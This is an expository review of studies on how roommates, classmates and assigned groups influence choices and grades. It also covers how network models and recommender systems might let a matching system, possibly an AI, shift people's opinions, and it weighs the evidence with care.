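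The sex ratio of a class can also affect what its members study, at least for a while. In *Peers' Composition Effects in the Short and in the Long Run* (2015), Anelli and Peri followed 30,000 Italians from high school into work. Boys from classes that were at least 80% male were more likely to start degrees in mostly male fields such as engineering and economics. Many later switched, and boys from these classes were no more likely than other men to graduate in those fields. They also did worse at university, but earned about the same afterward. Girls' choices didn't clearly depend on the sex ratio.

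### Why some companions matter and others don't

*Do peers influence occupational preferences?* (Jones and Kofoed, 2020) found little sign that roommates, company members or older cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point affected how cadets ranked the branches of the army, except perhaps in the first few weeks. West Point seems an ideal place to study peer effects on careers because it assigns cadets at random to companies and rooms. Cadets must serve in one of 16 branches after graduation, and they rank the branches repeatedly over their four years.

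In these studies, smaller groups did not consistently have more influence, though their members may know each other better. Harvard's sections of 80 or more affected start-ups, while roommates at Dartmouth and West Point, who had the closest contact of all, hardly affected each other's choices. At Bocconi, the effect of one more economist was only 0.8 points when De Giorgi and colleagues counted as peers all of the roughly 670 people who had shared at least one course with a student. But one person in 670 is a much smaller share of the group than one in 18, so this doesn't show that large groups have less influence overall.

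Companions may influence people only while they are in contact, but contact alone may not be enough to create an influence. The surge after Harvard's reunions supports the link to contact, as does the gradual fading of the link between groupmates' workplaces in Copenhagen. Bocconi students also chose their majors right after the semesters they had spent together. But West Point cadets ranked the branches while they were living together, and living together made little difference to their rankings.

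Whether peers have useful knowledge explains more of the pattern. Former founders know why companies fail, and a groupmate in Copenhagen may know of a job, but cadets have not yet served in any branch. In a survey by Jones and Kofoed, cadets seemed not to regard each other's information as credible, and relied on mentors and on the features of the job. At the Air Force Academy, third-year students who were bad at sports didn't discourage others from entering the same field, perhaps because a student's athletic ability isn't evidence about an engineering course.

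In *Interfirm Relationships and Business Performance*, Cai and Szeidl (2018) tested the role of information directly. They studied 2,820 young companies in Nanchang, China, whose managers were interested in joining a business association. They randomly assigned 1,500 of the managers to groups of about ten that met monthly for a year. The managers usually toured one member's company and then discussed business for hours. By the end of the year, the meetings had raised revenue by 8.1% compared with companies that had no group, and a year later the gain was 10.3%.

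These figures measure the value of being in any group, but a matching system would also need to know which group is best. Here too, it mattered who was in the group, since firms grew faster when the lottery had placed them with larger firms. The researchers then told some randomly chosen managers about a government grant and a savings product. Managers whom the researchers had not told about an offer were about 30 percentage points more likely to apply for it if others in their group had been told. News of the grant spread less in groups with more competitors, whom it could have helped, while news of the savings product spread just as well in those groups. A matching system would therefore have to find people who know something useful and have no reason to withhold it from the group.

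Knowledge gained from peers can't explain all of this influence. Bocconi students followed peers who had sat through the same lectures, and executives learned nothing about running a company from a friend's lucky year. A more serious exception involves West Point cadets from slave states, who had to choose between the Union and their home region in the American Civil War. *Comrades and Cause* (Guo, Jackson and Jia) used nearly random differences in the makeup of classes and found that these cadets were more likely to join the Union army if more of their classmates came from free states. Northern classmates had no obvious expertise on that choice. They may have changed what the Southerners believed, or made it harder for them to fight against friends.

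## Can a planner who picks the groups do better than chance?

A planner could put former founders and heavy drinkers where they would have the most effect, while a lottery places them at random. An AI that chose the groups might therefore achieve more than lottery results suggest, but it could only move people around, so every good companion who joined one group would have to leave another. When economists designed squadrons at the US Air Force Academy to help the weakest students, those students got lower grades than similar students in random squadrons.

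### Why reshuffling cancels out

For students, the linear-in-means model that Shue used for Harvard's executives looks like this:

student's mark = a + b × own ability + c × peers' average ability

Suppose four students share two rooms and c is 0.1, so each student gets a bonus equal to a tenth of their roommate's ability. The table compares two ways of pairing them.

| Student | Ability | Bonus when strong students room together | Bonus when strong students room with weak ones |
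|---|---|---|---|
| Pat | 90 | 8 (with Lee) | 5 (with Sam) |
| Lee | 80 | 9 (with Pat) | 6 (with Cam) |
| Cam | 60 | 5 (with Sam) | 8 (with Lee) |
| Sam | 50 | 6 (with Cam) | 9 (with Pat) |
| Total | | 28 | 28 |

Mixing the rooms gives Cam and Sam three points each and costs Pat and Lee three points each.

The same thing happens in larger groups. In a group of *n* students, each student is one of *n* − 1 peers for each of the *n* − 1 others. A student with ability *x* therefore adds c × x / (n − 1) to each of the others' marks, which comes to

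(n − 1) × c × x / (n − 1) = c × x

This total is the same whoever the others are, so the average mark is always a + (b + c) × average ability. *From Natural Variation to Optimal Policy?* (Carrell, Sacerdote and West, 2013) points out that sorting people into groups then brings no overall gain. The same algebra applies to opinions if we replace ability with position on a left-right scale.

### Four ways around the limit

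The result depends on the model's assumptions, and it only concerns the average over everyone. A planner might get around it in four ways:

- Some people may respond more strongly than others. If Sam's bonus is a fifth of the roommate's ability instead of a tenth, moving in with Pat is worth six extra points to Sam instead of three, and the mixed rooms come out three points ahead.
- Effects may not add up evenly. If one disruptive pupil spoils a lesson and a second makes it only slightly worse, a school loses less by putting both in the same class.
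- Some people may have far more contacts than others, and so count in more people's averages.
- The planner may care only about certain people. Someone who wants Cam and Sam to do well will choose the mixed rooms and accept the losses to Pat and Lee.

A political campaign would often fit the last case, since it may need votes in a few districts more than a shift in the national average.

In *Peers as treatments*, Krauth (2025) proved more generally that reassigning people leaves the average unchanged whenever swapping one peer for another has the same effect on everybody, regardless of who else is in the group. Krauth then looked at Project STAR, an American experiment on class size that assigned pupils to classes at random. In a class of 16, replacing a random girl with a random boy lowered boys' math scores by about 0.049 SD and girls' by 0.019 SD. If boys really are more sensitive to male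 classmates, a school can raise the average by spreading boys evenly across classes.

But the gain over random classes would be only about 0.008 SD in math and 0.002 SD in reading, and both figures could be due to chance. Random assignment already mixes boys and girls fairly well, so a planner has little to improve. Krauth also found no clear sign that boys and girls respond differently or that effects depend on the rest of the class, but the sample was too small to rule out either.

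### The designed squadrons

The Air Force Academy was an unusually good place to test a planner, because first-year students have little company outside their squadron and all take the same core courses and exams. Carrell and colleagues began with six graduating classes that the academy had assigned to squadrons at random. They divided students into thirds by predicted GPA, based on test scores, school records and other traits. GPA in the weakest third rose by about 0.046 points when the share of squadron mates with verbal SAT scores in the top quarter of the class rose by ten percentage points. The other two thirds showed no clear effect. Weak students therefore seemed to respond more strongly to these peers than other students did, and such a difference is one of the things that lets a planner do better than random assignment.

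The academy's leaders wanted to reduce the share of students on academic probation, then about 20%. About 2,700 students entered in 2007 and 2008, and the researchers randomly chose half of them to join squadrons by the usual lottery. Software sorted the other half to give the weak student with the fewest high-verbal peers as many as possible, while keeping squadrons equal in size and spreading women, athletes and minorities evenly.

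The software filled some squadrons with many weak students, many high-verbal students and few in between, and filled the others mostly with middling students. High-verbal students made up 38% of a weak student's squadron mates, up from 28% under the earlier lotteries. The next table compares the predicted effect on GPA with the actual effect.

| Students | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|
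| Weakest third | +0.053 | −0.061 (p = 0.055) |
| Middle third | +0.016 | +0.082 (p = 0.041) |
| Strongest third | +0.003 | −0.012 |
| Everyone | +0.015 | +0.001 |

The weakest students' GPAs fell by about 0.09 standard deviations and the middle third's rose by about 0.12, where one standard deviation was about 0.66 grade points. The overall average hardly changed, as the linear-in-means model would predict. But the design lowered the grades of the weakest students, whom it was meant to help, and raised those of the middle third, whom it was expected not to affect.

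We can be more confident that the prediction failed than that the design did harm. The weakest students' loss had a p-value of 0.055, so it could still be chance. But when Carrell and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which their model was correct, the weakest students did worse under the design in only 39. The academy doesn't seem to have changed in the meantime, since weak students in the half of the same classes assigned by lottery still appeared to benefit from high-verbal peers.

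### Who studied with whom

Putting weak and strong students in the same squadron didn't ensure that they would study together. In a later survey, the researchers asked students to name up to five study partners and five friends from their first year. They then calculated how much weak students' study partners and friends would have differed between designed and random squadrons if students had chosen them at random from their squadron, and compared this with the actual difference.

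| Share of weak students' companions | Difference if picked blindly | Actual difference |
|---|---|---|
| Weak students among study partners | +12.5 points | +17.1 points |
| High-verbal students among study partners | +10.3 points | +6.4 points |
| Weak students among friends | +13.5 points | +20.1 points |
| High-verbal students among friends | +11.2 points | +0.4 points |

The software had put weak students in squadrons with more high-verbal students, but the weak students made almost no additional friends among them. Instead, they befriended the other weak students the software had put in their squadrons. Strong students in the designed squadrons also avoided weak ones, both as friends and as study partners.

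Only about a quarter of the students gave usable answers, but the academy's roommate records show the same pattern. In the second semester, when students could choose a roommate, weak students in the designed squadrons were 9.5 percentage points less likely to room with a strong student. The makeup of those squadrons alone would have produced a difference of 4.7 points.

One result that doesn't fit is that weak students in the designed squadrons studied with slightly more students from the strongest third than they would have by picking at random, even though they studied with fewer high-verbal students. Carrell and colleagues also couldn't rule out that weak students did worse because there were no middling ones around. Perhaps a middling student is easier to ask for help, or introduces weak students to strong ones. The middle third may have done well in their own squadrons because they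 no longer spent time with weak students.

In either case, the academy controlled squadrons much more tightly than most institutions could, and it still couldn't control whom students turned to for help. A political planner would face the same problem. If a program put ten committed socialists and ten committed conservatives in a hall and moved the moderates elsewhere, the two sides might form separate circles of friends, each more united than before.

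### Groups that a lottery rarely draws

A planner who learns from lotteries knows most about the groups that lotteries often produce. If half the pupils in a school are boys and classes have 16 pupils, about 79% of random classes will have between six and ten boys, and only one in 65,536 will be all boys. Krauth had too little data to estimate the effect of single-sex classes without assuming that each additional boy has the same effect as the last.

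Krauth thinks the designed squadrons failed because they lay outside the range of the earlier data, where a small error in the model could matter a great deal. They were unusual in having so many weak and strong students together with so few in between, which no single number would have made obvious. High-verbal students, for example, made up at most 41% of a weak student's squadron mates in the designed squadrons, while under the lottery the figure had sometimes reached 50%. A few earlier squadrons had the same mix by chance, and their weak students had, if anything, done slightly better than others, so the earlier data gave no warning.

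A planner also has to choose particular people, who may differ from the average for their type. Researchers can use a lottery to estimate what happens when a random boy replaces a random girl, but the specific boy a planner moves may be quieter or more popular than most. An AI with detailed records might be able to use such differences, but it couldn't learn how from the average for boys.

An AI could also learn by trying out its own designs. Another round at the academy, for example, could have tested whether middling students would again benefit from having their own squadrons. Such trials would be slow, because each takes months and needs a new class of students. Carrell and colleagues concluded that they knew of no method for turning such estimates into reliable policy.

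### Predicting who will get along

If the academy's plan failed because students avoided each other, a planner might do better by predicting who will get along. Li, Mak and Wang (2019), in *Reconsidering Peer Assignment Optimizations*, tested whether personality matters. In 21 primary school classes in Hubei, China, schools assigned seats by lottery among pupils of similar height, and each pair shared a desk for a semester. The pupils answered a 60-item personality questionnaire.

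A high-scoring deskmate helped weaker pupils only if the two had similar personalities. A deskmate whose earlier Chinese score was 10% higher raised a weak pupil's final Chinese score by about 1% when the gap between their personalities was 1 SD smaller than average, lowered it by about 1% when the gap was 1 SD larger than average, and made almost no difference when the gap was average. Some studies of roommates and lab partners may have found average effects near zero because opposite effects like these cancelled out.

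The researchers then calculated the best way to pair weak pupils with strong ones in each class. Pairing them by earlier scores alone was hardly better than chance. Pairing them by personality as well raised weak pupils' predicted scores by about 4% in Chinese and 2% in math in a typical class. *Deskmates* (Li, Mak and Wang, 2020), a later version of the study, put the gain at 2% to 6%. But nobody seated pupils according to these plans, and the predicted gains are probably too high because the researchers scored the pairings with the same equation they had used to choose them. An equation estimated from 21 classes will overrate some pairs by chance, and a search for the best pairs tends to select those.

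A good match may also not last. Over the semester, 49% of the pairs grew further apart in personality. When Li and colleagues repeated the calculation with new questionnaire answers, the best partner changed for at least 95% of pupils in every class, although some of this is probably noise in young children's answers. Teachers in these schools already use trial and error, moving deskmates who quarrel, and the researchers think this may work better than a single calculation. An AI could do the same, but to steer beliefs it would need to learn about changes in opinion as quickly as a teacher notices a quarrel.

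Wang, Bedant and colleagues (2024), in *From Friendship Networks to Classroom Dynamics*, tried to predict the friendships themselves. They used survey data on 5,860 pupils whose Chinese middle schools were supposed to have assigned classes at random. Their method has three steps:

1. A neural network estimates how likely each pupil is to choose each classmate as a best friend. It uses only what a principal could know on the first day, such as gender and class rank in sixth grade.
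2. A statistical model estimates how much friends matter. When friends' average sixth-grade rank was ten percentile points higher, a pupil scored about 0.13 SD higher on a cognitive test in eighth grade.
3. A search program splits the pupils into two classes at random, then swaps pairs of pupils between the classes and keeps the swaps that raise the average predicted influence of friends.

The linear-in-means result does not apply here because pupils no longer influence their classmates equally. Popular pupils influence more classmates than unpopular ones do, and a pupil's popularity depends on who else is in the class. The program can therefore put high achievers where many classmates will befriend them, and disruptive pupils where few will.

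In simulations, the program's classes raised the average peer effect by 1.9% compared with random classes. Test scores would rise by much less than 1.9%, since friends account for only part of a pupil's score. Part of the gain came at the expense of a few pupils, who were predicted to form a clique with disruptive classmates and do much worse. When the researchers penalized such unequal outcomes, the gain fell to 1.2%.

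Wang and colleagues did not try these classes in a real school, and there are reasons to doubt that the gain would appear in one. The survey recorded only summaries of friendships, such as whether most of a pupil's best friends were girls, so the researchers could check the network's predictions against those summaries but not against actual pairs of friends. The data also appear to come from the national survey in which Xu and Zhu found that many of the "random" classes probably weren't random. And the network was trained on ordinary classes, so its forecasts for designed ones could be wrong, as the forecasts at the academy were. Better prediction may reduce the problem of avoidance, but nobody has yet shown this in a real classroom.

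### How often a shared desk leads to friendship

Even a planner with good forecasts needs some matches to become friendships. At Sciences Po, a week together made two new students 17 percentage points more likely to be friends, but those students were strangers in a new city. Rohrer, Keller and Elwert (2021) studied pupils who already knew each other in *Proximity can induce diverse friendships*. They randomized seating in 182 classrooms in rural Hungary for one semester, then asked nearly 3,000 pupils to name up to five best friends in their class. Sharing a desk raised the chance that two pupils named each other from 15.3% to 22.3%.

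About seven in every 100 pairs, then, were mutual friends who otherwise wouldn't have been. Some may have been old friends who would have drifted apart, since the experiment couldn't separate new friendships from preserved ones. About a tenth of pupils named no friends, and under the most pessimistic assumptions about them, the increase fell to four percentage points. *Classroom Seat Proximity Predicts Friendship Formation* also found that pupils tended to befriend new seatmates even after months in the same small class, so close contact seems to do more than make pupils familiar with each other.

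Li and colleagues found that 30% of pupils in the Chinese classes named their deskmate as one of six friends early in the experiment, and only 22% still named that deskmate after a semester. Most pairs weren't friends by this measure, even though they sat side by side for the whole school day and often ate breakfast and lunch at their desks.

The Hungarian seating plan encouraged friendship most between pupils who were already alike. Rohrer and colleagues scored each pair's similarity in gender, ethnicity and grades. Sharing a desk raised the chance of friendship by 11.7 percentage points for very similar pairs, but by only 1.5 points for dissimilar ones. Gender mattered most, with increases of 13.1 points for two boys, 9.3 for two girls and 2.3 for a boy and a girl. Differences in grades mattered much less, and the results for ethnicity were unclear.

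The difference between 11.7 and 1.5 is large for a planner. If each additional friendship moved a pupil's opinion by 0.3 SD and sharing a desk had no other effect, placement would move opinions by an average of 0.035 SD in similar pairs and less than 0.005 SD in dissimilar ones. The study didn't measure political similarity, so these figures only illustrate how much influence a planner could lose if pupils avoided befriending those with different politics.

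Dissimilar pupils may still be worth pairing if a planner can bring them together in several ways. In the model that Rohrer and colleagues used, two pupils become friends when their inclination toward friendship passes a threshold. Sharing a desk seemed to raise this inclination about equally for all pairs, but dissimilar pairs started much further below the threshold. If further contact had the same effect, also putting them on the same sports team and school bus might make friends of more of them, though the study did not test this.

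A planner also has to balance how much two people disagree against how likely they are to become friends. Suppose people become friends as often as groupmates did at Sciences Po, and every friend moves a person the same fraction of the distance between them. Among 100 pairs three points apart on the political scale, about 12.5 become friends, so the disagreement between friends totals 12.5 × 3 = 37.5 points. Among 100 pairs five points apart, fewer than five become friends, so the total is less than 25 points. On these assumptions, a planner who wanted to move a student to the left would do better to choose a roommate moderately to the student's left than one from the far end of the scale.

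## What changes when influence spreads through a whole network?

A student who changes their mind because of a roommate may then change the minds of friends the roommate has never met. Studies of assigned companions mostly measure only the first of these changes. Mathematical models of opinion also track the later ones, and in some of them a matching system can shift a population's average opinion just by deciding who has the most contacts. Whether it can do so in reality depends on how people respond to the opinions they hear, and the models make different assumptions about that.

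### Repeated averaging

The simplest model comes from DeGroot (1974). Everyone starts with an opinion, written as a number between 0 and 1. In each round, everyone replaces their opinion with the plain average of their contacts' opinions from the round before.

Suppose that ten people have three contacts each, and that influence runs both ways between contacts. Pat holds view 1 and the other nine hold view 0. Since everyone has the same number of contacts, everyone counts equally, and the group settles at

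3/30 = 0.10

Now a matching system introduces Pat to all nine of the others and arranges the nine in a ring, so that each of them knows Pat and two neighbors. They still have three contacts each, but Pat has nine. In the first round, Pat hears nine people who hold view 0 and drops to 0, while each of the others averages 1, 0 and 0 and rises to 0.33. In the second round, Pat rises to 0.33 and the others fall to 0.22. After a few more rounds, everyone is close to

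9/36 = 0.25

The group ends up two and a half times as far toward Pat's view as before, because Pat's opinion now enters nine averages instead of three. Pat's arguments are no better, and the others are no more open to them.

The fractions follow from a total that never changes. Multiply each person's opinion by their number of contacts and add up the results. In the second network this gives 9 × 1 + 27 × 0 = 9, and it still gives 9 after every round. Once everyone holds the same view *v*, the total is 36 × *v*, so *v* must be 9/36. A person's network weight, the share of the final opinion that comes from their starting opinion, is therefore

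network weight = person's number of contacts / everyone's contacts added together

A planner can use this to change the average, which reshuffling equal groups leaves unchanged. The planner can also increase Pat's weight by keeping the others apart. If the other nine know only Pat, Pat's weight is 9/18, or one half. (In the strict model, Pat and the others would then swap opinions forever, but their opinions settle at 0.5 if everyone also gives some fixed share of weight to their own current view.) No one can have a weight above one half in a two-way network, because each of a person's contacts also adds one to someone else's count.

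The effect looks large in a group of ten people. In a population of 1,000 with ten contacts each, 50 supporters of a cause have a combined weight of 5%. If a matching system doubles the supporters' contacts to twenty and keeps everyone else at ten, their weight rises to 1,000 of 10,500 contacts, or 9.5%. This nearly doubles the supporters' influence but moves the average opinion by only 4.5 points out of 100.

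### People who keep part of their first opinion

In DeGroot's model people forget where they started, so a connected group normally ends in full agreement. A single person who never listened would eventually convert everyone else, even with only one contact. Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) made the model more realistic by letting people hold on to part of their first opinion. Wu, Abebe and Mendler-Dünner (2026), in *Reaching a Consensus in Predictive Loops*, use this version:

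new view = (1 − α) × first opinion + α × contacts' average view

If α is 1, this is DeGroot's model, and if α is 0, people ignore their contacts. *Towards Consensus* (Rácz and Rigobon, 2022) uses a slightly different version, in which people treat their first opinion as if it came from one extra contact. The next table shows where the ten people's average opinion settles under each assumption.

| Assumption | Everyone has three contacts | Pat meets all nine others |
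|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, α = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, α = 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, first opinion counts as one extra contact | 0.10 | 0.10 |

In the last row, the planner can't move the average. Pat ends at 0.18 and the others at 0.09, so Pat has pulled them up by as much in total as they have pulled Pat down. This is true of any two-way network under this version. When opinions stop moving, each person's shift from their first opinion equals the sum of the gaps between their contacts' views and their own. Pat's gap to Lee is the negative of Lee's gap to Pat, so the gaps cancel and the shifts add up to zero.

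The two versions differ in how firmly popular people hold their opinions. With one extra contact, Pat gives their own first opinion a weight of one tenth, while someone with three contacts gives theirs one quarter. Popularity spreads Pat's opinion but also makes Pat easier to sway, and the two effects cancel out. If α is the same for everybody, popular people are no easier to sway than others, and a planner gains by giving supporters more contacts. The planner's power over the average depends on which assumption is closer to the truth, and neither paper tests this.

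In both versions, the effect also lasts only as long as Pat's extra contacts do. People's final opinions depend on their first opinions and their present contacts, so without the extra contacts everyone drifts back, as the Norwegian recruits did after boot camp. In DeGroot's model, by contrast, the shift to 0.25 would be permanent.

### People who ignore distant views

Bounded-confidence models assume that people are influenced only by those whose opinions are already close to their own. *The Effect of People Recommenders on Echo Chambers and Polarization* (Cinus, Minici and colleagues, 2021) uses a common form of this rule, in which a listener moves a fifth of the way toward the other person's opinion if the two are less than 0.2 apart, and otherwise doesn't move. Someone at 0.30 who talks with someone at 0.45 moves to 0.33, but a talk with someone at 0.60 has no effect.

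Under this rule, introducing Pat to the nine others would change no one's view, even over ten years, because Pat's view is a full point away from theirs. The system would need to introduce each student to a series of people with views in between. If a student at 0 meets a companion at 0.15, the student moves to 0.03. Ten companions, each 0.15 beyond the student's current view, would move the student to 0.30. The system would have to find a real person with the right view for each meeting, so it would need a large population and good information about it.

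The rule also makes moderates important to someone who wants to keep two sides apart. Suppose three people hold opinions of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.65. The outer two ignore each other, but both listen to the one in the middle, who can gradually bring them together. If the system matches the moderate with other people instead, the outer two stay at 0.35 and 0.65.

The evidence for such a cutoff is indirect. In *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, Luan, Pansanella and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets from Reddit and Twitter. Users replied to or followed people within a narrower range of opinion than chance would produce, especially when following accounts on divisive topics. This fits bounded confidence, but the data record whom people engage with, not who changes their minds, so ordinary homophily could also explain the pattern. The estimates from Sciences Po were also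 too imprecise to show whether friends ignore opposing views.

### Suggesting friends of friends

Systems that recommend new contacts often pick people who already share contacts with the user. Santos, Lelkes and Levin simulated this method in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (2021). It produced tight-knit communities whose opinions could then polarize, although nobody in the model was trying to avoid disagreement. They also simulated a population in which some people move toward those they disagree with and others move away. Linking people who shared few contacts made opinions in that population more moderate.

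*How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) reports a similar result from an adaptive voter model, in which people either copy a contact's opinion or replace the contact. When people could replace contacts only with friends of friends, the network ended up more polarized than when they could connect with anyone who agreed with them. It also broke into many small pieces instead of the usual two.

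*Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization* (Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues, 2026) compares recommending people with similar opinions to recommending people with shared contacts. In each round of the simulation, everyone accepts one suggested contact, drops an existing contact at random, and then moves toward the views of their remaining contacts. Contacts with extreme views have only limited pull, and people who hear nothing about the topic slowly lose interest in it. The researchers chose settings under which a fixed or randomly changing network always reaches agreement, so any lasting division must come from the recommender.

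Linking people by opinion and linking them by shared contacts both divided the population once the recommender relied strongly enough on similarity. Linking by opinion produced two separate groups of about the same size, and the population's average opinion was near neutral. Linking by shared contacts produced one large majority and many small opposing communities, so the average leaned to one side. Adding a weak preference for shared contacts to a recommender that mostly matched people by opinion kept the network connected and made opinions less extreme.

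However, dividing people is easier than steering them toward a chosen side. When the simulated population reached agreement, it was equally likely to end at either extreme. A planner with a political aim would need to tip it toward one of them, and the study didn't test whether a recommender could do that.

Cinus and colleagues found that the starting network matters too. They simulated networks of 400 people with and without a recommender, 500 times for each, and measured how closely people's opinions matched those of their contacts on an index from −1 to 1. Recommenders increased this likeness when people in the same community mostly agreed but still had many links to other communities. Where the communities were already separate, the recommenders had little effect, and some mixed them together. In one of the networks most prone to this increase, a standard recommender raised the index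 by only 0.08 when people made room for each new contact by dropping someone at random, but by 0.76 when they dropped someone they disagreed with. Most of the recommender's effect may therefore come from giving people chances to act on their own preference for like-minded contacts.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a study with a similar result. When people were strongly inclined to be influenced by opinions like their own, polarization increased less with every recommender tested than it did from this bias alone in a fixed population. The recommenders seem to have introduced people to a wider range of others than they would otherwise have met.

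### A planner with full information

Most recommenders in these simulations have no political goal. Rácz and Rigobon instead studied a central planner who wants to reduce polarization, which they measure by adding up everyone's squared distance from the average opinion. The planner knows every person's opinion and can add enough links to give each person one new contact on average. They assume that everyone accepts the new links and that contacts always pull each other's opinions closer.

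Finding the best set of links would take far too long, so the planner adds one link at a time. One method connects the two people who currently disagree most. Another adds the link calculated to reduce polarization fastest, and it works slightly better in most of the networks. The table compares this second method with adding links at random.

| Network | Random links | Planned links | Typical distance from the average, before and after planned links |
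|---|---|---|---|
| 548 Twitter users discussing a debate in Delhi | −39% | −88% | 0.017 → 0.006 |
| 1,222 American political blogs | −40% | −78% | 0.173 → 0.082 |
| 1,000 simulated people, a few with very many contacts | −21% | −64% | 0.041 → 0.025 |
| 1,000 simulated people, linked at random | −10% | −41% | 0.016 → 0.012 |

On Twitter, the planner's first 50 links alone halved polarization, but the last column shows that the model had already nearly removed disagreement among users before the planner acted. Their typical distance from the average opinion was less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a large percentage reduction was a small change in opinion. The result for the blogs is more meaningful, since the model left liberal and conservative blogs well apart before the planner acted.

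The planner did less well than on Twitter in networks where a few people had very many contacts, probably because one more contact hardly affects someone who already has hundreds. Rácz and Rigobon also show that for most missing links, there is some pattern of first opinions for which adding the link would increase polarization. Because all shifts add up to zero in this version of the model, even a planner with full information can change only how far apart people's opinions are, not the average opinion.

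Their planner wants agreement, but a company that wants satisfied users may produce the opposite. As Rácz and Rigobon recount, Chitra and Musco (2020) modeled an administrator who adjusts a network to reduce the disagreement people meet, and found that this could greatly increase polarization. More encouragingly, Wang and Kleinberg's *On the Relationship Between Relevance and Conflict in Online Social Link Recommendations* compares 13 recommenders in the Friedkin-Johnsen model and finds that some of those best at suggesting relevant contacts also reduced conflict more.

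These results conflict less than they seem to, because they come from models with different assumptions. A new link usually brings opinions together if people always move toward their contacts' opinions and never lose old contacts. But if each new contact replaces an old one, suggesting similar people removes the links that held the network together. *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions* cites work by Mäs and Bischofberger, who found that whether personalization should polarize people depends largely on the model of opinion.

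### When the system learns from the opinions it changes

Wu and colleagues add a platform that predicts each person's opinion and shows them matching content. People then talk with their contacts, and the platform learns from their new opinions and predicts again. The model is relevant to an AI that controls both introductions and content, although the platform in it doesn't choose anyone's contacts.

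Suppose Lee starts at 0 and moves to 0.1 after talking with Pat. The platform then shows Lee content that fits a view of 0.1, so Lee starts the next round of conversations closer to 0.1 than to 0. Lee's first opinion counts for less with each round. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model, people's first opinions limit the planner's power, and this feedback weakens that limit. If the platform's content fully determines where people start each round, the group ends in complete agreement, as in DeGroot's model.

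In the ten-person example, with α at 0.1, introducing Pat to everyone raised the average only to 0.12. If people also take nine tenths of their starting view in each round from the platform, the average is 0.19 under Wu and colleagues' equations. The researchers also prove that in a network where everyone knows everyone, pushing one person toward a view moves the others further the more open they are to the platform.

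The model's assumptions favor the platform. It sees everyone's true opinion, and people drift toward whatever it predicts. When the researchers ran the model on real friendship networks from Yelp and Pokec, a Slovak social network, they set people's openness to the platform at about 0.9 on average without measuring it. Feedback alone doesn't push opinions in a particular direction. If everyone has the same number of contacts and is equally open to influence, accurate predictions bring people closer together but leave the average opinion unchanged.

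### Networks of language models

Some researchers replace the equations with language models that write posts and react to them. Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, simulated 100 users discussing remote work. In some runs they added 200 links, which raised the average number of contacts from about five to nine. In others they kept the original links and showed each post to four extra people.

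Both methods increased polarization, measured as the variance of opinions on a scale from −1 to 1. Polarization was 0.64 without recommendations and 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them. Linking people with shared contacts caused the smallest increase. Part of the effect arose because users with more contacts see more posts. When the researchers stopped each run after the same number of views, linking people raised polarization by only 0.04 or 0.05 compared with the runs without recommendations.

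The simulated users behaved a little like people in a bounded-confidence model. They were most likely to change their opinion after a post 0.4 to 0.6 points from their own position, and much less likely after one from the opposite extreme. They also responded to tone, which the equations leave out. When the researchers added a dismissive sentence to a post, readers who disagreed moved an average of 0.06 points toward the writer's position, instead of 0.23.

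It isn't clear how far any of this applies to people. After a message from the other side, the language models moved further toward their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the model. One model tended to move toward the negative end of the scale and another toward the positive end. These tendencies could produce polarization, or shift the average, whatever the network looked like. The simulated users also accepted every suggested contact and remembered no earlier conversations.

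### Models without measurements

The main objection to this work is that few of the models use measured peer effects. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) noted that research on how friend recommenders might affect polarization had consisted only of simulations. *Consensus or conflict?*, a broader review of recommender systems, found direct evidence about what people see, but weaker and less consistent evidence about whether this exposure changes their attitudes. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, ran experiments on YouTube and found that video recommendations had little effect on polarization, but they did not test recommendations of contacts.

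The results for the Twitter network in Rácz and Rigobon's study can depend heavily on an unmeasured number, the weight users give their contacts. Users had about 13 contacts on average, and the model gives each contact as much weight as the user's own initial opinion. Each contact's weight is then 1/14, which is close to some estimates for roommates. But the 13 contacts together account for 93% of the user's opinion, and the roommate studies give no reason to believe that an online acquaintance counts as much as a roommate. If contacts had less weight, users would disagree more to begin with, and each new link would change that disagreement less.

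A realistic model also needs to specify how long a round takes. Suppose the ten people follow DeGroot's model but move only a tenth of the way toward their contacts' average each year. With Pat at the center, the group's average rises from 0.10 to 0.12 after one year and to 0.17 after four, still well short of 0.25. A matching system would have to keep Pat at the center for more than a decade to get most of the effect, even as the others moved away, changed jobs and made friends it hadn't chosen.

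## What is known of the algorithms that already introduce people?

Companies and governments already run software that introduces people. Users turn down many of its suggestions, whereas many of the network models assume that people accept whatever contacts a planner picks for them. Experiments with such software have measured its effects on jobs, cooperation and political hostility, but seldom on beliefs.

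### Suggested contacts and groups

Social networks run the largest matching systems, which suggest people to connect with. LinkedIn calls its list of suggestions People You May Know. For two members who aren't yet connected, LinkedIn predicts how likely one is to send an invitation, how likely the other is to accept it, and how much the two would interact afterward. It then combines these predictions using weights it sets. A company that wanted to influence opinions could add a prediction of how far each new contact would shift a member's views, as the hypothetical housing office did with roommates.

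But one more contact adds little to a large network. American members in LinkedIn's 2019 experiments had several hundred connections on average. In DeGroot's model, a member who gave equal weight to 500 contacts would take about 0.2% of their next opinion from a new one. A suggestion would have to lead to something closer, such as a job or a friendship, to matter much more than that.

Rosenfeld, Thomas and Hausen found in a survey of Americans that about 39% of heterosexual couples who met in 2017 had met online. Partners may spend decades together, far longer than roommates usually do. But the software had less control over who met than the 39% figure suggests, because most dating apps let people choose among many profiles, and some couples met on websites that weren't meant for dating.

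Networks also suggest groups to join. According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, reported by The Wall Street Journal in 2020, the company's own recommendation tools accounted for 64% of joins to extremist groups. That figure describes how people arrived, and some of them might have joined without the suggestion. For example, if 64 of a group's 100 members joined by clicking on a suggestion, but 40 of those 64 would otherwise have found the group through a search or a friend, the suggestions caused only 24 of the joins.

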